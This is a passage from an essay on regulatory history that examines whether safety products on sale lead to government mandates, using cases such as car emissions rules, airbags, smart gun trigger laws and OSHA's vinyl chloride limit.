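| Age checks, Australian social media | By 2019 | No reliable figure | 2024: reasonable steps to exclude under-16s | Campaigns for an age limit | At least 5 / 6 |

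The lags between a product's sale and its mandate are long, but they depend heavily on the starting point. If the count starts with the air brake that worked on long freight trains, the wait for the 1893 mandate was about six years instead of 24. The share of cars already equipped before a mandate also varied widely, from a few cars for shoulder belts to nearly all new cars for front lap belts. Most new cars already had automatic emergency braking when NHTSA required it in 2024. Governments do not appear to step in at any particular level of use.

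In most of these cases, a safety startup that needed a mandate to create its market would have had to survive for about a decade or longer before getting one.

### Accidents or supply?

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for such waits in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on nearly 250 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. In Kingdon's account, specialists work on solutions for years, often without a particular problem in mind. Problems gain and lose public attention for other reasons, such as a disaster or new statistics. Political conditions also change independently, through elections, campaigns and shifts in public mood. A new law becomes likely in the short periods when a problem has attention, a solution is ready and the political conditions are right. Kingdon calls these periods "policy windows", and advocates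 can use them to present their solution as an answer to the current problem.

Kingdon found that ideas last longer among specialists if they look technically feasible and affordable, which gives a product already on sale an advantage. But the product doesn't create the opportunity to pass a mandate. If Kingdon is right, selling safety products affects what governments require after an accident or scandal much more than when they act.

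Seat belts fit this account best. They were on sale throughout the period from 1955 to 1966, so their availability can't explain why Roberts failed in 1958 but Congress voted unanimously in 1966. Rising deaths, the hearings and General Motors' detectives explain the change much better.

On the railways, the supply of safety equipment and attention to accidents changed at almost the same time. Terrible accidents had been front-page news for decades, and a senator had called for a federal investigation as early as 1871. Freight trains got a workable air brake in about 1887, and the accident statistics followed in 1889. Either change could explain the Act of 1893, and the dates don't show which one does.

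Electronic stability control (ESC) is the best evidence that products already on sale can lead to a mandate. No single disaster came just before the rule, though rollovers had been in the news since the Firestone tyre recall of 2000. Thousands of people had been dying in rollovers every year, but NHTSA now had a device that prevented many of the crashes, and data from real roads to show it.

Those data existed only because manufacturers had sold cars with ESC before anyone required it. The same rule left out roll stability control, a newer system meant to stop vehicles from tipping over, because NHTSA had too little data to judge whether it worked. Volvo's early sales had helped the shoulder belt requirement in the same way in 1967. This is probably the most convincing way a product on sale can lead to a mandate. Early customers produce evidence that a laboratory can't, and a regulator can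 use it against an industry that doubts the product.

An available product and a steady run of accidents may not be enough to bring about a mandate. Block signals keep trains apart by controlling when each one may enter a stretch of track. The commission asked Congress to require them in 1903, and members introduced a bill in 1905 and in every later session. Railways had them on more than 76,000 miles of line by 1911, and collisions and derailments killed 4,163 people between 1907 and 1911. Congress still hadn't passed the bill when McChord spoke in 1913. He admitted that some of the worst collisions had happened on lines with block signals, because engineers sometimes missed or ignored them. This may have weakened the case for requiring the signals.

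Kingdon's account is hard to test because it can fit almost any history. A supporter can attribute a law's passage to an open window, and its failure to a closed window or a solution that wasn't ready. To test the account properly, researchers would have to identify the windows without knowing which laws passed. The account would also have to explain why US regulators tried to require airbags before carmakers had a finished product.

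### The problem with a list of successes

The table could not show that products on sale cause mandates, however long it grew, because it includes only products that were eventually mandated. Suppose companies sell 100 safety products and governments mandate 10 of them. A table of those 10 would show a product on sale before every mandate, but it would leave out the 90 products that were never mandated. Suppose also that there are another 50 risks for which nobody sells a product, and governments impose mandates for 5 of them anyway. The chance of a mandate would then be 10% with or without a product, but nobody could tell that from the table of 10.

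A fair test would count how many of the safety products introduced to a market in some period became mandatory. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), an NHTSA study, estimates that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the US between 1960 and 2012. It partly meets this standard because it includes improvements that the government never required, such as pretensioners, which tighten a seat belt in a crash, and load limiters, which let the belt give a little when it presses too hard. But it concentrates on technologies connected with federal standards, so it would miss a product that regulators had ignored. Outside the car industry, saws that stop the blade when it touches skin have been on sale since 2004, and no federal rule requires them.

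Public worry about a danger can create both customers for a product and votes for a mandate, in which case neither causes the other. Companies also often develop or install a product because they expect a mandate. New York's law led the major manufacturers to put anchor points in every new car years before the federal standard, and the 2005 law was probably the reason for some of the ESC in those 2011 production plans. In Britain, companies built age checks for pornography sites because Parliament had already voted to require them.

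## Laws that take effect once a product is available

A few laws turn Mawby and Landes's argument into a rule by approving a mandate in advance but suspending it until someone certifies or sells a qualifying product. Under these trigger laws, the mandate doesn't have to wait for an accident or a scandal, because the legislature has already made the political decision. The laws are a fairly direct test of whether a product brings a mandate, and they show how companies behave when they know that a qualifying product will bring one.

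### California's two-device rule

In December 1959 California's health department announced limits on car exhaust that meant cutting hydrocarbons by about 80% and carbon monoxide by about 60%. The limits had no force until the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Act of April 1960, which created a state board to test devices against them. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's timeline of early emissions law, nobody had to comply until a year after the board had approved two suitable devices. After that, most new cars would need an approved device to be registered.

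*Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, explains why the law required two devices. (Kennedy had written the 1953 legal opinion against Hahn's proposed device rule.) One reason was to avoid giving a single maker a monopoly. California's attorney general thought the rule was also meant to encourage research, since some 44 devices were in development at the time, and therefore refused to count one design made by two companies as two devices. Opponents replied that many more children would have been crippled if the Salk polio vaccine had had to wait for a competitor.

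Miller and Solomon's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (2009) points out that, as a side effect, the rule gave carmakers an incentive not to admit to any progress of their own until two devices had approval. The paper draws on Krier and Ursin's *Pollution and Policy* (1977), the standard history of the period.

The carmakers were already avoiding competition over exhaust devices. From 1955 they shared emissions technology free of royalties, and in 1958 a committee of their trade association favoured "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device, so that no company could win publicity by going first. But Chrysler's engineers concluded in March 1962 that they could meet California's limits with a leaner fuel mixture and different ignition timing. Chrysler angered the other companies by announcing road tests that November, and it applied for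 the board's approval in July 1963. General Motors and Ford had described their own systems, which pump air into the exhaust to burn off pollutants, at an engineering conference in 1962. The industry had therefore made the technology public, and at most hid how soon it could be ready.

By January 1964 the trade association knew that the board would probably soon approve two devices. Its engineering committee adopted the goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. An internal memo of March 9 used the phrase "holding the line" and suggested that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies would have to answer that they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 models. The next day the association announced that its members aimed to comply starting with the 1967 models.

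On June 17 the board approved four exhaust devices, all from independent manufacturers, about three years after their makers applied in 1961. Three were catalytic converters and the fourth was an afterburner, which burned the fumes in a flame. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported the makers' cost estimates as £18 to £43 installed, or roughly $50 to $120 at the time. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory for most 1966 models. A committee report from August, in the California Air Resources Board's *Resolutions Index*, described the law as now "activated".

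On August 12, five months after asking for a 1967 start, the four big carmakers told the board that they could equip most of their 1966 models after all, using their own systems. The board passed a resolution congratulating each of them.

None of the four independent devices went onto a new car. They were less finished than their approval implies. The board's staff had recommended the afterburner although its makers had no adequate data beyond 12,000 miles, no final warranty and no firm price. The staff expected the makers and the carmakers to increase production and correct small faults later. The staff's report appears in the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers compiled for a later Supreme Court case, so the selection probably favours their side. Still, the report gives some support to the complaint about engineering time.

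In September 1965 the board restricted the four approvals. The three converters would count only if California made regular servicing compulsory, which a new state law had ruled out, and the afterburner cost too much for used cars. The board doubted that the devices would still meet the limits after a year without servicing. The carmakers' systems also came with instructions for annual maintenance, but the board let Chrysler's approval stand for the 1966 model year. The ruling didn't affect General Motors or Ford, because it covered only approvals granted before July 13, 1965, and the board had approved their systems on July 14.

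The carmakers' systems had the same weakness. When the board tested 532 equipped cars from 1966, more than half exceeded at least one of the limits, and Los Angeles County's pollution agency predicted that nearly all would fail by 50,000 miles. The carmakers blamed poor maintenance. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which California did not yet regulate, had gone up.

Cars already on the road might have been another market for the independents, but the legislature capped the price of an exhaust device for a used car at $65, including installation, and the afterburner cost about $85 to $90. Norris Thermador, which made one of the converters, could perhaps have met the cap. But Louis Fuller, the county's pollution chief, told legislators in March 1966 that the company was reluctant to invest millions of dollars while the law still required a second device and might change again. Kennedy and Weekes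 describe how the legislature then agreed to accept a single device if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year and lasted 50,000 miles, and if its owner licensed other manufacturers to make it. California kept using triggers for used cars. The *California Retrofit Emission Control Program* (2021), a reposted state document, describes two later programmes under which the state had to mandate devices once it had certified them.

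A trigger had already gone wrong in a different way for used cars. In December 1962 the board approved two devices that stop fumes escaping from the engine's crankcase, which triggered a requirement for owners of older cars to install one. Two years later, owners received a confusing pink notice with their registration forms. It demanded a statement under penalty of perjury. After strong protests, the legislature halted most of the programme in 1965. The mandate had taken effect without anyone finding out whether drivers would accept it.

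In January 1969 the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" pollution devices, Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported. The two sides settled that autumn with a consent judgment that ended the technology-sharing agreement and barred the companies from exchanging unpublished information on pollution control or filing joint statements with regulators. The carmakers admitted nothing, and a federal appeals court later dismissed antitrust suits by 22 states and others, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). No court therefore decided whether there had been a conspiracy, though the March 1964 memo is hard to read as anything but a plan to delay.

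The two-device rule made delay more valuable, because each approved device brought a mandate closer. But it can't have been the original cause of the delay, since the Justice Department dated the conspiracy from 1953, seven years before the Act.

For Mawby and Landes, the California case is encouraging about mandates but not about startups. Outside suppliers developed safety products that triggered a mandate a year earlier than the industry wanted. This is the clearest case I know of supply leading to regulation. But the suppliers sold nothing to the carmakers, because the carmakers could build their own systems and did so as soon as they had to. Many independent suppliers left the field. Miller and Solomon report that these companies thought California's process too unreliable to justify the investment. In 1967 the state health department complained that the rejection of the independents'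 devices had removed much of the carmakers' incentive to develop better ones.

### New Jersey's smart gun law

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, fires only for an authorised user. In 2002, New Jersey passed a law that would ban the sale of almost all other new handguns once smart guns were available. They would count as available once one production model had been delivered to a dealer in any state. After the attorney general reported that smart guns were available, the state police would have up to 23 months to list approved models, and the ban would begin in the sixth month after the list, for a total of up to roughly two and a half years. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* gives the period as 30 months, while WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* gives it as three years.

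Loretta Weinberg, the law's main sponsor, hoped it would encourage companies to develop smart guns. But selling one would also trigger a delayed ban that many of a company's customers hated. In 2014 two gun dealers, one in California and one in Maryland, planned to sell a German pistol, the Armatix iP1, which worked only near a special watch. Both backed out after many angry calls and messages, and several death threats to the Maryland shop's co-owner. Weinberg offered to repeal the mandate if the National Rifle Association would promise not to obstruct the technology, but she got no reply.

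That November, New Jersey's acting attorney general reported that the iP1 did not qualify. Anybody could fire it if the watch was within about ten inches, so it did not reliably restrict the gun to its owner. The dealers had faced threats and given up the gun over a ban that selling it would not have triggered.

It is harder to say how many smart guns the law kept off the market. Bryan Miller, a campaigner who had helped to pass it, told WHYY that gun companies knew how to make them but refused because of the law's trigger. Scott Bach, who ran the National Rifle Association's state affiliate, said the technology didn't exist. The New Jersey Institute of Technology had a prototype with 32 sensors in the grip that recognised its user more than 99% of the time, but no manufacturer took it up. Even a failure rate just under 1% could put off someone buying a gun for self-defence. Gun owners were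 also hostile to smart guns before the law passed. They boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after it agreed with the federal government to develop smart guns, among other things. So the law's trigger probably weakened a market that was already weak.

New Jersey replaced the law in 2019. The original mandate had not taken effect in 16 years, according to Giffords, a gun-safety organisation. Under the new law, a state commission sets performance standards and keeps a roster of approved smart guns. Once the first gun is on the roster, every dealer has 60 days to offer at least one approved model for sale, but may keep selling ordinary handguns. The penalties are small, starting with a fine of up to $500.

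New Jersey's revised law still takes effect once a smart gun is available, but it gives gun owners much less reason to keep the first one out of shops. In April 2023 a Colorado company, Biofire, began taking orders for a pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face. The change in the law may have made that easier, though cheaper sensors could explain it just as well.

### Microstamping, copyright and message scanning

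A 2007 California law required microstamping in new pistol models from 2010, but only once the state's Department of Justice had certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer without patent restrictions. Microstamping engraves tiny characters inside a pistol, usually on the firing pin, so that each shot leaves a mark on the cartridge case that police can trace. In 2012 the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group that opposed the mandate, paid a $555 fee to stop a key patent from lapsing, which could help delay the requirement.

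The attorney general certified the technology in May 2013, and the mandate took effect. The certification dealt with patents and did not require anyone to show that a finished pistol was on sale. Manufacturers did not bring out microstamping pistols, but kept selling older models, which the law exempted, and stopped adding new models to California's list of approved handguns. A federal judge blocked the requirement in March 2023. Later that year, California passed a new law that bars dealers from selling new semiautomatic pistols without microstamping from January 2028, if the state first finds the technology viable and the parts available.

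US copyright law has a trigger that has gone unused for much longer. Since 1998, online services have had to accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting copyrighted works to keep their protection from liability for what users upload. A measure qualifies only if copyright owners and online services developed it by broad consensus in an open process, and if it is available on reasonable terms and does not impose substantial costs on the services. By 2020, according to the US Copyright Office, no measure had qualified. Suitable technology existed, as YouTube had been matching uploads against a database of copyrighted works since 2007, but the services had little reason to join a consensus that would give them a new duty. The consensus requirement remains because Congress did not pass a 2022 bill that would have let the government designate measures without it.

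Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages, and terrorist material in public posts. Ofcom or a body it appoints can accredit only technology that meets minimum accuracy standards the government has approved. Messaging companies objected that no technology could scan encrypted messages without weakening their security, and a minister told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom would not order scanning unless it was technically feasible. When Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, it had accredited nothing. But for abuse material, Ofcom can also order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a technology that meets the standards, an option the other trigger laws lack.

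### Why companies conceal what they can do

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) treats the carmakers' behaviour as a game between an industry and a regulator that knows less than the industry about what it could develop. If the industry does well now, the regulator learns that more is possible and can set a stricter standard later. A company may therefore do less research than it could, or reveal less of what it has achieved, even when the technology is quite cheap.

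A trigger law makes this problem worse because the penalty for showing a working device is the mandate itself. In an invented example, a carmaker has a working device, and a mandate would cost it $10 million a year over the next ten years, or $100 million in total. Being the first to announce a device would bring it $20 million in extra sales. Another device already has approval, so the mandate starts at once if the carmaker discloses its own. If it conceals the device, there is a 50% chance that an outside supplier will trigger the mandate anyway, and the carmaker can then release its own device.

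The carmaker loses $80 million if it discloses and an average of $50 million if it conceals, since concealment carries a 50% chance of losing $100 million. Concealment is the better choice as long as the chance of an outsider triggering the mandate is below 80%. Once an outsider triggers it, the carmaker no longer gains from concealment and admits that it can comply. This is roughly what happened between June and August 1964.

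The supplier is in a worse position. Suppose that developing a device costs it $10 million and that it would earn $60 million if the carmakers had to buy from it. If there is a 90% chance that they have devices of their own in reserve, its expected earnings are only $6 million, less than the cost of development, so it should stay out. When suppliers stay out, an outsider is less likely to trigger the law, and carmakers can conceal their own devices even more safely.

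The table shows the carmaker's choice under different rules. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and anything not mentioned in a row stays the same.

| Rule | Discloses | Conceals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger law as above | −80 | −50 | Conceal |
| Outsiders 90% likely to trigger it | −80 | −90 | Disclose |
| Government orders worth 40 for the first to disclose | −40 | −50 | Disclose |
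| Mandate starts after five years if nothing triggers it sooner | −80 | −75 | Conceal |
| Smaller mandate, costing 1 a year | +10 | −5 | Disclose |
| Mandate starts now, whatever anyone discloses | −80 | −100 | Disclose |

Government orders are the easiest of these to try, and Los Angeles County tried them. In January 1964 it said it would buy Chryslers for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles only if they had the company's exhaust package. Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford soon began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county, months before the board approved any exhaust device. The orders were small by Detroit's standards, but they gave companies that had agreed not to compete a reason to compete.

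California's two-device rule may have helped here too, by accident, because Chrysler could apply for approval in 1963 knowing that one device would not trigger the mandate. Under such a rule, the incentive to conceal is strongest for whichever company would supply the second device. If a law needs only one device, however, a single independent supplier can trigger it without waiting for a competitor. The 1966 change for used cars moved toward this design and used licences to deal with the monopoly problem. I think a one-device rule is better where outsiders are likely to develop a device first, but it does not pay them for doing so. A prize for the first certified device would pay them even if the big companies then used their own devices.

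New Jersey's replacement law is an example of the smaller mandate. If the first approved product adds one model to the shelf instead of triggering a ban on most of the others, few people will try hard to stop it. But such a mandate may achieve very little. A legislature could start with a small requirement and raise it later, but companies would expect the increase and again have an incentive to stop the first product.

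It also matters who can decide whether the requirement takes effect. US copyright law gives the companies that would bear the duty a say in whether any measure qualifies. Under the microstamping law, an opponent could delay the requirement just by keeping a patent in force. An independent test that any inventor can apply for is harder to block, and the 1964 approvals show that it can work even against a united industry. Britain's "best endeavours" power goes further, because a company can't escape it by having no working product. Ofcom would still have trouble telling whether a company had failed despite a real effort or on purpose.

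A date in the law removes the advantage of concealment if it comes soon enough. In the table, a date five years off isn't quite soon enough, because the carmaker still gains by hiding its device until then. Firms must also believe that the government will keep to the date. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) examines rules that require firms to invest before the rules take effect. If the firms don't invest, enforcing the rule can become so costly to society that the government would rather give in, and firms that expect this have less reason to prepare.

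## Mandates issued before a product existed

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. It set these deadlines without waiting for anyone to certify a device, and nobody knew how carmakers would meet them. Some rules like this failed, but others worked well, so a mandate can succeed even when companies cannot yet buy what it requires.

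### The 1970 Clean Air Act

The National Research Council quotes Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor in the Senate, as saying that the Act should establish "what the public interest requires to protect the public health", even if industries had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Waiting for finished devices had brought little progress in California or elsewhere.

The Act limited each car to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and carmakers could use any technology to meet the limits. EPA could postpone the limits for a year if companies had tried in good faith and failed. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

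EPA soon postponed the deadline by a year, as Dexter (1979) describes in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation. By early 1972 five companies, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, had asked for the extension. Engelhard, a metals and chemicals firm developing a catalytic converter with Ford, said its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles. Later that year it reported a successful test over the full 50,000 miles the law required. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free fuel and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. EPA refused the extension at first, but a federal appeals court ordered new hearings, and the agency granted it in 1973.

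EPA also set interim limits for 1975 that many cars could not meet without a converter. Lead ruins converters, so EPA had to change the fuel as well. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the agency's rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters to 1974.

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system, where metals such as platinum speed up reactions that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The first type, the oxidising catalyst, dealt only with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The National Research Council's figures show how fast converters spread among new cars and other light vehicles sold in the US:

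| Model year | Three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both | Oxidising catalyst | No catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | – | 100% |
| 1975 | 2.4% | 80.7% | 16.7% |
| 1978 | 3.6% | 88.0% | 8.4% |
| 1980 | 4.6% | 94.4% | 0% |
| 1981 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0% |

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. A three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel, so an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer must keep correcting the mixture. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

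In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that a Volvo with this system had met all three of the Act's original limits, even after 50,000 miles. It also used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models. Critics pointed out that the car had a small engine and expensive fuel injection, and that its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. But other carmakers adopted similar systems within a few years. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, traces the computerisation of cars partly to this work on emissions, a result nobody foresaw in the 1970s.

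By then the original deadlines no longer applied. EPA had granted another delay in 1975 because of a fear, which turned out to be unfounded, that converters would emit dangerous sulphates. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit to 1 gram per mile, a cut of about 75% instead of 90%. So the Act achieved most of what Muskie wanted, but five or six years late.

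### Evidence from patents

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, looked for the effect of these laws in 2,098 US patents on car emissions control that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured the strictness of the rules by official estimates of how much emissions equipment added to the cost of a car. They tested whether higher costs went with more patent applications in later years, estimating the effect separately for seven periods and controlling for the total number of car patents.

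The link was clear in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress passed its two most demanding laws, and it was stronger in the first period. It held for both carmakers and their suppliers. Applications fell from the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, a decade in which Congress did not tighten the limits.

This is decent evidence that the laws caused firms to invent, but it rests on only two bursts of lawmaking, and other things changed in the same years. The result also depends on treating the periods separately. In their companion paper on emissions and safety, Lee and colleagues estimated one average effect for the whole period and found no significant link for emissions. They attribute this to the quiet 1980s, which is plausible. The companion paper's data begin in 1968 and include only ten more patents, so if the searches were otherwise the same, firms were patenting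 very little before the Act.

The companion paper also found that airbag patents increased with the cost of meeting safety rules. Both mandates therefore seem to have encouraged invention, but airbags took far longer than converters to become standard.

### The airbag's long delay

According to Albaum, an inventor filed the first patent application for a car airbag in 1952. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring automatic restraints. Its 1970 rule gave carmakers until July 1973 to fit them for the front seats and until July 1974 for the rest. The rule set injury limits for dummies in 30-mile-an-hour crashes and did not name a device, but Transportation Secretary John Volpe had made clear that it meant airbags.

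Henry Ford II and Iacocca complained to President Nixon in April 1971, and that October the department accepted the seat belt interlock as an alternative. In 1972 a court suspended the standard until the government specified a better crash-test dummy.

General Motors went ahead anyway. It tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sensor systems and offered airbags as an option on some cars from the 1974 model year. By 1976 it had sold only about 10,000 cars with them, even though buyers who chose an airbag avoided the unpopular interlock. General Motors then dropped the option and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule. This case is harder to reconcile with Mawby and Landes's argument than the Clean Air Act is, because the public could buy the safety product for about three years and its poor sales gave the industry another argument against a mandate.

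Transportation Secretary William Coleman then decided against a requirement in 1976, and the next year his successor, Brock Adams, issued one that would begin with 1982 models. In October 1981, under Secretary Drew Lewis, NHTSA repealed it before it took effect. The agency no longer expected the rule to save many lives, because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic seat belts that people could detach and leave detached.

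Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags, and that the agency had given no reason for not doing so. It wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The Court told the agency to reconsider but did not restore the mandate.

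Elizabeth Dole, the next secretary, issued a new rule in 1984. It covered 10% of cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all cars made from September 1989 (Nishida, 1996, *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations*). Dole would have dropped the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989, but they did not. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts, and put them in about 27 million cars between 1987 and 1994.

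According to Albaum, a former officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags, customers preferred them because they thought them safer. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in its American-made cars in 1988. A 1991 statute finally required airbags by name, and NHTSA's 1993 rule required them at both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. By 1994, about 84% of new cars already had at least a driver's airbag. So 24 years after its first deadline, a standard that began as technology-forcing mainly required what most carmakers were already doing.

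### Why the airbag took longer

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the two mandates and attributes the difference to politics and to how the government carried out each policy, rather than to cost or technical complexity. In Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the argument, EPA was more credible because Congress had written the emissions limits into law. EPA could suspend the limits briefly, but a longer delay needed a new Act. NHTSA had written the airbag rule itself and could postpone it, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting it.

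Each new Secretary of Transportation could reconsider the airbag requirement, and several did. The emissions limits were also postponed, but EPA had to hold hearings and set interim limits, and most carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet those interim limits.

Lee and colleagues are not fully convinced by Gerard and Lave, who they think treat the technology as a black box and assume that a device was ready once a carmaker had introduced it. A system that carmakers and suppliers must develop together may need much more work after its introduction.

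Airbags also had a cheap alternative, the seat belt, and officials could always hope that more people would wear one. Carmakers tried other ways to clean up exhaust, but cars had no existing device that would have cleaned it if drivers had only used it. The comparison cannot easily rule out that this difference affected the outcomes.

Cost was probably less of an obstacle than it seemed. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, found that airbag costs fell sharply once carmakers produced them in large numbers. The industry's cost forecasts tended to be too high, sometimes on purpose, because they assumed small production runs. Forecasts by government and campaigners were often too low. General Motors' 10,000 airbag cars in three years were too few to bring the price down, but a mandate would have raised production enough to do so.

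### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of a rare liver cancer that struck at most 30 people a year. Companies had reported 13 deaths by the time the Second Circuit appeals court ruled in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975).

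In April 1974, OSHA cut the limit on workers' exposure from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry reported that mice had developed the same cancer at 50 ppm. In October, OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

No plant was known to have reached that level. Manufacturers relied on a study by the consultants Foster D. Snell, which concluded that plants making vinyl chloride could get down to 2–5 ppm and PVC plants to 10–15 ppm, and that anything lower was doubtful or infeasible. The study predicted that getting vinyl chloride down to an undetectable level would raise its price by 72%, from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound. The Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, admitted that everyone's forecasts, including those of the unions who thought 1 ppm achievable, were "essentially conjectural".

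The court upheld the limit in January 1975. It accepted that plants could not soon reach 1 ppm for every job, but the industry had also called 50 ppm impossible and then made large improvements within weeks. The limit was less strict than it appears because companies could give workers respirators where engineering fell short. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a 1975 comment in Environmental Law Reporter, observed that the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

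The industry complied for much less than forecast. In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's predictions with the results and found that companies had spent roughly a quarter of the predicted $1 billion or so. They learned to strip leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic, which also let them reuse the gas. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) counts OSHA's own analysis among the overestimates. It argues that agencies often overestimate costs because they use poor data, cautious assumptions and "static analysis", which leaves out whatever firms will invent once they have to.

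### When forcing works

A technology-forcing standard needs a target that everyone can measure the same way. The Clean Air Act limited emissions in grams per mile, measured in a set driving test. OSHA chose a limit of 1 ppm because that was about the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect. The court suspended the first airbag rule because it had no equally good test.

The Clean Air Act shows, within a single law, that partial demonstration of a technology also matters. California had approved converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1964, and Congress eventually enforced the full cut for both. Technology to control nitrogen oxides was far less developed in 1970, and Congress weakened that limit.

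California's mandate for zero-emission cars had a similar problem. In 1990 the state required them to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales by 1998. Electric cars existed, but their batteries were heavy and expensive, and the state dropped that target in 1996. Lee and colleagues attribute the mandate's limited results to the state of the technology, though they credit it with encouraging hybrids. A deadline can also put a device on the road too early, as happened with the truck brakes that malfunctioned in the 1970s.

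Penalties work only if firms believe the government will impose them. A carmaker faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold in breach of the Clean Air Act, but no government was likely to shut down the whole American car industry. The threat became more believable when some companies could comply. In December 1972 EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and General Motors later told Congress that its converters were ready for 1975 cars and would save fuel. Enforcement would then have hurt Ford and Chrysler without stopping car production.

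The regulator must also be able to judge the industry's claims. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel describes the technical assessments and hearings that EPA used between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether carmakers needed more time. OSHA looks weaker here. One of the Office of Technology Assessment's main criticisms was that OSHA poorly understood what leading-edge technology and new inventions could achieve. OSHA's vinyl chloride limit turned out to be achievable, but the agency had little evidence of that beforehand and was probably somewhat lucky.

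A few cases can't show how much each condition matters. Thousands of drivers owned airbags by 1976, a better demonstration than the vinyl chloride limit had, yet the airbag mandate still stalled. Political commitment may matter more than the state of the technology, as Gerard and Lave argue.

### The prototype objection

A defender of Mawby and Landes could reply that some supply existed before the mandate in all these cases. Firms were already selling catalytic converters for uses other than cars in the 1950s. Inventors had designed airbags long before 1969, and chemical plant operators knew some ways to reduce leaks. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing even requires the technology to have worked in an experiment or pilot.

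This is a good argument for funding research, but it doesn't support the claim that purchasable products lead to mandates. Mawby and Landes say that safety technology must be something you can buy because a laboratory result is not enough. In 1970 no carmaker could buy a converter that would meet the new limits for 50,000 miles. Suppliers had offered carmakers approved converters in 1964, but the carmakers turned them down, and the suppliers had no market until a stricter law created one.

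Some of the technology did not exist even as a serious prototype. Dexter dates serious work on the three-way system to the early 1970s, when engineers realised that they would need a major innovation to meet limits Congress had just passed. Cheap electronics arrived at about the same time and also helped make the system possible. If an early patent or a rough prototype counts as supply, then nearly every mandate has followed supply, and the claim that supply leads to mandates gives a founder no reason to start a company.

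Products did matter between the law's passage and its deadline. The mandate had led firms to develop the three-way converter, and Dexter thinks the converter's success in California was probably a major reason Congress kept the federal limits as strict as it did in 1977.

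## Suppliers and rivals who seek or resist a mandate

A company that sells a safety product has a reason to lobby for a mandate, since a mandate would turn a whole industry into its customers. If this lobbying reliably succeeded, the third premise of the argument would look much stronger. The best-documented attempt is by SawStop, an Oregon company that makes table saws with blades that stop when they touch a person. Its founders asked for a mandate in 2003, and the government formally abandoned the idea 22 years later.

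### A saw that stops at skin

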